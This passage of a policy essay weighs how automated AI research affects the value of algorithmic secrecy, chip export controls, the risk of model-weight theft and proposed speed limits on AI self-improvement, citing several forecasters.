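Automated research makes each month of delay worth more. If methods improved twice as fast as before, which would be ninefold a year, six months of secrecy would give a 3-fold advantage instead of a 1.7-fold one. If they improved ten times as fast as before, the advantage would be 243-fold, far larger than any plausible gap in chips.

How well a rival could do without the leader's methods would still depend on its chips. Under the feedback equation described earlier, complete secrecy would eventually turn a 10-fold chip gap into a 100-fold gap in effective compute. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead, but this holds only while the rival can't copy the algorithms.

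The most valuable thing to steal might be a model that can do AI research. Aschenbrenner worried most about China stealing the weights of such a model and using them to automate its own research. Restrictions on know-how wouldn't prevent this, because weights are a separate target. Chip controls would reduce the damage by limiting how many copies of the model China could run.

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected about 2,000 employees at the leading company to have access to its most important recent methods in 2026. He expected that number to fall to 200 and then about 100 during 2027 as AI took over the research. He thought even a group of 200 would probably include at least one spy or person acting under coercion. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective, since a government would also have to control every AI system capable of doing their work.

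Rhodium describes the fundamental question for American policy as whether fully automated research would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. The case for restricting both chips and ideas is strongest if the advantage is decisive, because even a few months could then matter enormously. If the effects are gradual, the drawbacks of secrecy have more time to build up.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for speed limits that would prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and for maintaining export controls. The export controls would make the speed limits less risky for the leader. A leader that deliberately slows down loses little ground to a rival that only copies it, but can lose a lot to one that makes its own discoveries, which a rival would struggle to do without chips.
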